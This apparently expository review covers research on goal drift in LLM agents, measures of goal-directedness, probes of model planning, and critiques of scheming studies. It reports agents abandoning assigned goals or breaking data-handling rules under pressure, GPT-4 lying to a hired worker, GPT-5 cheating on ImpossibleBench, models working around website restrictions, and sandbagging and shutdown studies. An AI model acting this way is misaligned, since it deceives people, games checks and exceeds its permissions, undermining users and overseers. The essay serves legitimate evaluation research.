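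- Some models may be better at reminding themselves of the goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a history written by Sonnet, and Sonnet drifted more when it continued one written by GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

The cleared-history test is the most convincing because it removed only the record of the agent's earlier trades and left its instructions and shares the same. The random-sentence test supports copying as the reason, but Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

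An earlier version of the paper, *Technical Report* (2025), recommends against using the test to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Sonnet. That version also notes that the study covered only goals given in a prompt, and that real agents would rarely face such a stark choice or such persistent pressure.

### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used the firm wording, ten seeds, and a score based on the fund's holdings at each moment, so an agent could return to zero by correcting its course. All the newer models stayed at or very near zero through 30 quarters of pressure.

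The researchers then had each model take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had run for 30 quarters and drifted from its goal. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without reasoning mostly continued the drift, even though their system prompt still contained the original goal. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Inherited drift matters whenever one agent hands work to another, and a test that starts every run with an empty history would not detect it.

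The researchers also switched the goal, this time from low emissions to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 32 quarters under the low-emissions goal and for ten more after the switch. Models that took over at that point had an even harder task, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten quarters. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly but kept the low-emission shares, much as Sonnet had kept its polluting ones in the earlier study. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required the agent to use the whole budget, including its current holdings. In a related test, GPT-5 mini often fell short without that requirement but followed the goal consistently with it. Some apparent drift can therefore come from an unclear instruction.

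A model can also get stuck in a pattern it set itself. In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to low emissions without announcing it. Qwen3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while Sonnet with reasoning usually switched.

Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The drift score was the share of possible ordering mistakes that the queue contained. Two insured and two uninsured patients allow four possible mistakes, so one uninsured patient directly ahead of one insured patient gives a score of 0.25. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3 still showed notable drift. The agents may have recovered more easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.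 These experiments used only five seeds.

### Other reasons for leaving a goal

When an agent stops following its instructions, drift is only one possible explanation. It may have lost the instruction, had a good reason to change course, or met a conflict with values it learned in training. An evaluator can separate these by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the Lisbon agent stops looking for the cheapest trip:

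| Possible reason | Invented case | Change to the test | Expected result if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | A summary of the history left out the request for the cheapest trip | Restore the request | The agent looks for the cheapest trip again |
| Drift through copying | The agent has just booked flexible fares for ten other travellers and books one here too | Clear the history but keep the request | It books the cheapest fare |
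| Justified change | The traveller wrote that she would pay more for a direct flight | Put the same words in an airline's advertisement | It ignores them |
| Conflict with trained-in values | A web page about emissions put it off the cheapest flight | Ask for the trip with the lowest emissions and use a web page about prices as the pressure | It keeps to the goal much better |

Many harnesses shorten an agent's history by replacing older parts with a summary, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows that this can make models forget a rule they were given. Chen gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. No model did so while the full history was visible, but after one round of summarising, they broke the rule in 30% of runs.

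The violations came from runs in which the summary had dropped the rule. In a subset that a language model checked, agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary kept it. The agents that broke the rule no longer had it in their context, so they were not disregarding it. A missing instruction cannot explain the drift in the investment fund, where the system prompt remained in place.

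Justified changes of course are harder to identify because agents are supposed to adjust their plans when circumstances change. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for telling acceptable adjustments, such as changing priorities after new intelligence arrives, from drift, such as pursuing a mistaken reading of the commander's intent.

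Whether a model is pursuing the goal it was given often depends on who has the authority to change that goal. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user's message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time, whereas the Gemini models usually followed the user. A travel agency might want its agent to follow the user when a customer changes her mind, while an investment fund might want its agent to keep to the system prompt. Evaluators should therefore decide in advance whose messages can change the goal, and tell the agent. How well a model obeyed the system prompt in this test also poorly predicted how well it resisted goal drift.

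An evaluator can test whether a goal conflicts with a model's trained-in values by swapping the goal and the pressure. The older models in the investment fund test drifted more from profit towards low emissions than the other way round. This might reflect a trained-in preference for low emissions, but Arike and colleagues caution that the messages in one direction may have been more persuasive.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested three pairs of values, swapping which value in each pair the agent was told to favour. A coding agent received 12 requests in a row under a standing rule, such as skipping a repeated security check for speed, and the code contained comments arguing against the rule. In other runs, the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. They ran each of three models ten times per condition.

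GPT-5 mini followed the speed rule at first but broke it in every run by the ninth request. It showed no comparable drift when the rule favoured security. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also stopped following a rule that required them to pass on full user records when comments appealed to privacy. They almost never broke the opposite rule, which was to anonymise the records. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes broke the anonymisation rule under pressure, exporting the records in full and openly reporting that it had done so.

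Even in this design, some violations were probably ordinary mistakes. When the rule was to write passwords directly into the code, GPT-5 mini and Grok broke it more and more often without any pressure. A pattern search counted these cases as violations, but a language model checking for deliberate violations did not flag them. The three pairs all involved security or privacy, so the results don't show whether agents drift the same way between ordinary preferences, such as readable code and fast code.

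## What the results show about agency

So far, "agent" has meant a model in a loop that acts, sees the result and acts again. By that definition every system in these tests is an agent. Philosophers usually mean more by the word: an agent does what it does because of something it is trying to achieve. The argument that language models are agents in this stronger sense has three steps:

1. The model reaches the goals people give it under many different conditions.
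2. The best explanation is that it represents the goal and chooses actions because they lead there.
3. Anything that does this is an agent.

The first step now has plenty of support. The best models finish ARC-AGI-3 games without being told the goal, and several kept to an investment goal through 30 quarters of pressure. Most of the disagreement is about the second step. The third is mostly a choice about how to use the word "agency", and it implies nothing about consciousness.

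### Is it enough that a goal predicts behaviour?

The second step is easy if we accept the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in saying a system has goals when doing so helps to predict it. An observer can predict a system from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as having beliefs and goals and working out what it would be rational for it to do. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance.

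*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. Someone who knows nothing about the bear's brain can still use that supposed belief to guess how bears will act as the climate changes. Similarly, anyone who supposes that the Lisbon agent wants a cheap trip can predict that it will look for another flight if the cheapest one sells out, which would be hard to work out from the model's billions of weights.

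One worry is that this makes goals too easy to attribute. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to convince everyone that it is a rock. Dennett can answer that attributing these goals is useless because simpler descriptions predict the same behaviour. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* counters that usefulness depends on a frame of reference, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Calling the choice arbitrary seems too strong for the Lisbon agent, because any observer who wants to predict its next action and cannot simulate the whole model has the same reason to think in terms of its goal.

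The rival view is that a goal has to be something inside the system that causes its actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes having a goal as having a mental state that steers behaviour towards actions likely to achieve the goal. For example, a person who wants to run the Boston marathon goes on practice runs. If she also wants to avoid injury, she still does the runs but lengthens them gradually. Changing one part of the goal changes her behaviour systematically.

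The two views lead to different conclusions about an imaginary agent that looks up every action in an enormous table. Attributing a goal to this agent might predict its behaviour perfectly, though nothing inside it would represent that goal. No real model could store a table that large, but a model might rely on many shortcuts that work in familiar situations and fail elsewhere. People who hold either view therefore have reason to test models in unfamiliar situations.

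### Putting a number on the intentional stance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's behavior by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The goal of getting cheese does not predict one particular behaviour, because a mouse that wants cheese may be good or bad at reaching it. The observer therefore considers every level of skill, using

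P(a) = e^(β·U(a)) / Σ e^(β·U(a′)),

where U(a) is the value of taking action a, here +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, and the sum runs over all possible actions a′. When β is zero the mouse moves at random, and when β is very large it almost always goes to the cheese. The best fit to this mouse is β = ln 2, which predicts the correct 80%. Its score is the average log-probability of its actions under that prediction, minus the same figure for random guessing:

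0.8·ln(0.8) + 0.2·ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores ln 2, or 0.69, the most possible for one choice between two actions.

The score depends on ability as well as on the goal. A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that barely cares about cheese could both score 0.19. When MacDermott and colleagues made a simulated agent act randomly more and more often, its score fell towards zero, even though its other moves still had the same goal. Everitt and colleagues' measure handles this better because it compares a model's performance with its own measured abilities.

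The score also depends on how difficult the goal is. In a small grid, enlarging the target area lowered even a perfect agent's score, because many different behaviors reach an easy target.

An evaluator also has to choose which outcomes to look at. A system that always responds to the same input in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would be pointless. For the Lisbon agent, the evaluator should look at the bookings. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure only on small grids, and computing it for a realistic task may be intractable.

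### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internal representations. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The picture always showed the whole grid. They ran the model ten times on each of 300 grids, which were 7 to 15 cells a side and ranged from open floors to mazes.

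The model chose a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the maze rather than to incidental features of its presentation. However, these changes may not reveal a directional bias. If the original routes already ran in all directions, a model that favoured moving right would do better on some rotated grids and worse on others, and the average would hardly change.

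The researchers then blocked the way to the goal with a locked door. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It can therefore move away from the goal when that is the only way to get there.

With the door removed but the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. For comparison, about half of all moves on an open floor bring the agent closer to any given square. In a third maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67% of runs.

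The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt also explained what keys and doors were, which may have implied that the key was worth having. Under either explanation, assuming that the model's goal is to reach the goal square predicts most of its moves, but doesn't account for its tendency to go for the key, which it was supposed to ignore.

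### Reading the model's map and plan

The researchers trained probes, which are small programs trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted the contents of each grid cell from the model's activity just before it began reasoning, and was right for about 70% of cells. A simpler, linear probe was right for only 39% of cells on grids where the first probe reached 76%.

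In the resulting map, the probe usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also marked neighbouring cells and often missed walls. Its top prediction for either position was on average less than two cells off, even on the largest grids.

A map like this could explain some mistakes, because a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right on the model's inaccurate map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But the real maze accounted for the model's moves better overall, with about 87% of moves optimal there and 82.5% optimal on the decoded map. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and goal raised the decoded map's figure above the real maze's, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

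Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves at once from its internal activity. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 66.5% using activity from afterwards. But it got all of the first five moves right more often with the earlier activity, 7.3% of the time. Random guessing among four directions would do this 0.1% of the time, though that is a weak baseline, since a guesser who knew that walkers often keep going straight would easily beat it. Still, the activity seems to contain some information about moves beyond the next one.

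A probe can decode information from a model's internal activity even if the model doesn't use that information. To test whether the model used the decoded map, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved. If the map were guiding the model, its moves should have changed to suit the new position. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the places where the probes had found the map, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it names its move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result is weak evidence that the model uses any particular map. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and a model may well spread such information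 too widely for a small edit to matter.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Interventions have worked better in a much smaller task. In 2025, a team at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The team found that internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to particular words or ideas) for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the first word of that line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line ending in "habit". In a sample of 25 poems, when the team inserted a feature for another word, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. This is much stronger evidence of planning than decoding provides, because changing the supposed plan changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme. But the team found such features in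 only about half of the poems it studied.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test. A feature counts as a plan for a later word only if it represents that word in advance and suppressing it changes the next word, removes the later word and changes something between them. Google's much smaller Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with "habit" but had no feature that passed. It seems to have picked the rhyme only when it reached that word.

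The researchers then took 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve. They could classify its method on 24 of them: it planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The base model, which had not been through instruction tuning, solved all 11 problems on which the tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it planned. In one of its six failures, the base model was already preparing for both the correct formula and a wrong one, and it reached the right answer when the researchers suppressed the wrong one.

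Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The example supports this, since the base model already had the right plan and only needed to drop a competing one. The gap in success rates is weaker evidence, because the problems that called for planning may have been harder.

Larger studies also find that models plan ahead inconsistently. Ma and Rui, in *Where’s the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme in three model families, more clearly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when writing. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead. According to *What's the plan?*, researchers can steer many models towards a chosen rhyme. These results are compatible, since a model may be able to write towards a rhyme supplied by researchers without usually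 choosing one itself.

Planning a trip requires much more than choosing a rhyme a few words ahead. A reasoning model can write down its plan and read it back, so it does not need to represent the whole plan internally before it starts.

### Must a capable agent have a model of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can recover a world model from the choices a sufficiently capable agent makes when given different goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in one state leads to another state.

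The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Its goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

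√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often a payment page accepts a card. Roughly speaking, they ask the agent to bring about either at most 30 acceptances in 100 attempts or more than 30. A capable agent picks the more likely option, so changing the threshold and finding the point where its choice switches reveals the probability.

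If the true probability is 50% and the agent handles sequences of 101 subgoals perfectly, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points. If the agent is only half as successful as it could be, the estimate is still within 10 points. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action, its choices may contain no information about the probabilities.

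Booking a trip breaks most of the assumptions. Prices change, the agent sees web pages rather than the airline's database, and it cannot return to its earlier state after paying for a non-refundable flight. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random. No one has shown that a language model meets the success requirement for all the goals in question, although the proof needs only n of them.

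The result may still hold approximately. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 states. Even when the agents failed completely at some goals, the researchers could recover fairly accurate probabilities from them as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and to randomness.

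The theorem supports only half of the second step in the argument about agency. It gives good reason to think that a very capable agent has information about what its actions lead to. Richens and colleagues state clearly that the theorem does not show that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem also assumes that the agent responds to goals, so it cannot show how, or whether, the agent represents them.

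### How far behaviour can reveal a goal

Even an agent that is known to have a world model can be hard to predict. Bellot and colleagues imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients whose blood pressure is held constant by another drug. They construct two world models that fit all the observations. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has, so they cannot predict which treatment it would choose.

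This example concerns beliefs, and the observer already knows what the AI is trying to maximise. When the goal is also unknown, the problem can only get worse. If the cheapest hotel was at the top of the list in every test, nobody can tell whether the Lisbon agent looks for the lowest price or takes the first result. But Bellot and colleagues also prove that observers can sometimes rule out particular actions in a new situation, especially when similar conditions were common in the old one. An evaluator can use this result by testing the conditions that matter, for example by shuffling the list.

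Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think the difficulty is more fundamental. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description fits what the mouse did, and more experiments only raise finer distinctions. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a system fits the observer's framework rather than an objective property of the system.

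They don't think that looking inside a system would settle the matter either, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance. However, classifying separately trained networks by their raw weights is much harder than reading the activity of one network, as the maze researchers did. The experiment shows that goals have no obvious common signature in the weights, which doesn't mean that nobody can find them.

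The point about fine distinctions is right, but an evaluator seldom needs to draw all of them. A travel agency needs to know whether its agent looks for the lowest price or takes the first acceptable one, and a few well-chosen trips can show which. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if their users state their assumptions.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Mistakes about goals are most serious in research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal that its developers or users would reject. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and many researchers took such anecdotes as evidence of language. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of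 his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI see similar problems in studies of scheming. In a well-known story, GPT-4 hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and lied to him that it was blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. In one study of sandbagging, researchers prompted the model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, so the results show little more than instruction-following. In other studies, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then counted drastic actions as scheming.

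One proposed way to check results from shutdown tests is to give the model a harmless version of the same conflict. Suppose researchers instruct a model to recommend one dessert but mention in the same prompt that another is better, and the model wavers between them. If it wavers just as much between finishing a task and letting someone shut it down, contradictory instructions may explain both results, and the shutdown result is no longer good evidence of a wish to survive.

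These criticisms are convincing for the studies they describe, but they apply less well to some later evidence. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 often cheated even when the prompt did not mention passing the tests. The models that Anthropic reported on in October 2026 worked around restrictions on real websites while doing ordinary tasks, without a fictional scenario that invited them to. Following instructions does not explain such cases well, though they are not necessarily scheming, since a model can break a rule without hiding it.

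Following instructions is also compatible with agency. A model that does what its prompt asks in many different circumstances may well represent the goal in the prompt and act on it. Summerfield and colleagues cast doubt on whether it has any goals beyond that one.

### Agents or libraries?

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject the comparison between large models and agents. They group large models with print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use what other people know. For example, they say someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. They argue that real agents act in a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and come up with new goals, and that large models are very far from doing this. Farrell and Shalizi make the same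 argument in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

The description fits a model that only answers questions, but it fits less well once a harness lets the model act and see the results. In ARC-AGI-3, the best models now work out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things and revising their guesses, which looks a lot like building and revising a model of a small world. But when researchers let models choose their own goals in a learning task, most either stuck with one solution or did badly.

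A system can be a social technology and still pursue goals. Farrell and colleagues note that people easily treat markets and states as if they were agents, which they regard as a mistake. On Dennett's view, treating such systems as agents is sometimes a good idea. We can predict much of what a company does by supposing that it wants to make money, even though it consists of people and paperwork.

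### Is a goal from a prompt the model's own?

The Lisbon agent looks for a cheap trip because a traveller asked for one. Summerfield and colleagues compare a prompted model to an actor. Playing a gangster convincingly does not mean that an actor wants to hurt anyone, and the performance is a poor guide to what the actor will do after the show. But unlike an actor pretending to shoot people, the agent really spends the traveller's money. During a run, the goal in the prompt can guide the agent's actions whether or not it is the model's own goal.

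An instruction-tuned model may be more like an employee who books cheap trips because it is her job. She would book expensive ones if her manager asked, but she is still trying to book cheap trips today. Her more lasting goal is to do her job. Similarly, MacDermott and colleagues note that an evaluator has to treat the instruction as part of the goal to measure how goal-directed an instruction-following agent is. An agent that books the cheapest trip when asked for the cheapest and the greenest when asked for the greenest looks inconsistent if the evaluator measures only price.

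An evaluator can test whether a model has goals beyond the prompt by changing the prompt and seeing what behavior stays the same. Suppose an agent books cheap trips when asked to, ignores price when the request doesn't mention it, and books the most expensive trip just as competently when told to. In that case, its pursuit of low prices came entirely from the prompt. If it kept booking cheap trips under all three requests, in different harnesses and with neutral wording, it would be reasonable to say the model itself preferred them. The evidence would be stronger if the agent gave up another assigned goal to get a low price, and if researchers could find an internal feature for low prices and remove the preference by suppressing it.

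Some evidence of this kind already exists. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini drifted from speed towards security but not from security towards speed. The useless key in the maze may be a weaker example. But a habit could produce either result. The evaluator would have more reason to call security a goal if the model found new ways to protect it when the familiar ones were blocked.

These preferences also came from developers, through training instead of a prompt, so a goal's origin cannot determine whether it is the model's own. People get many of their goals from parents and employers too. Trained-in goals differ from prompted ones mainly because they remain when the next user writes a different request.
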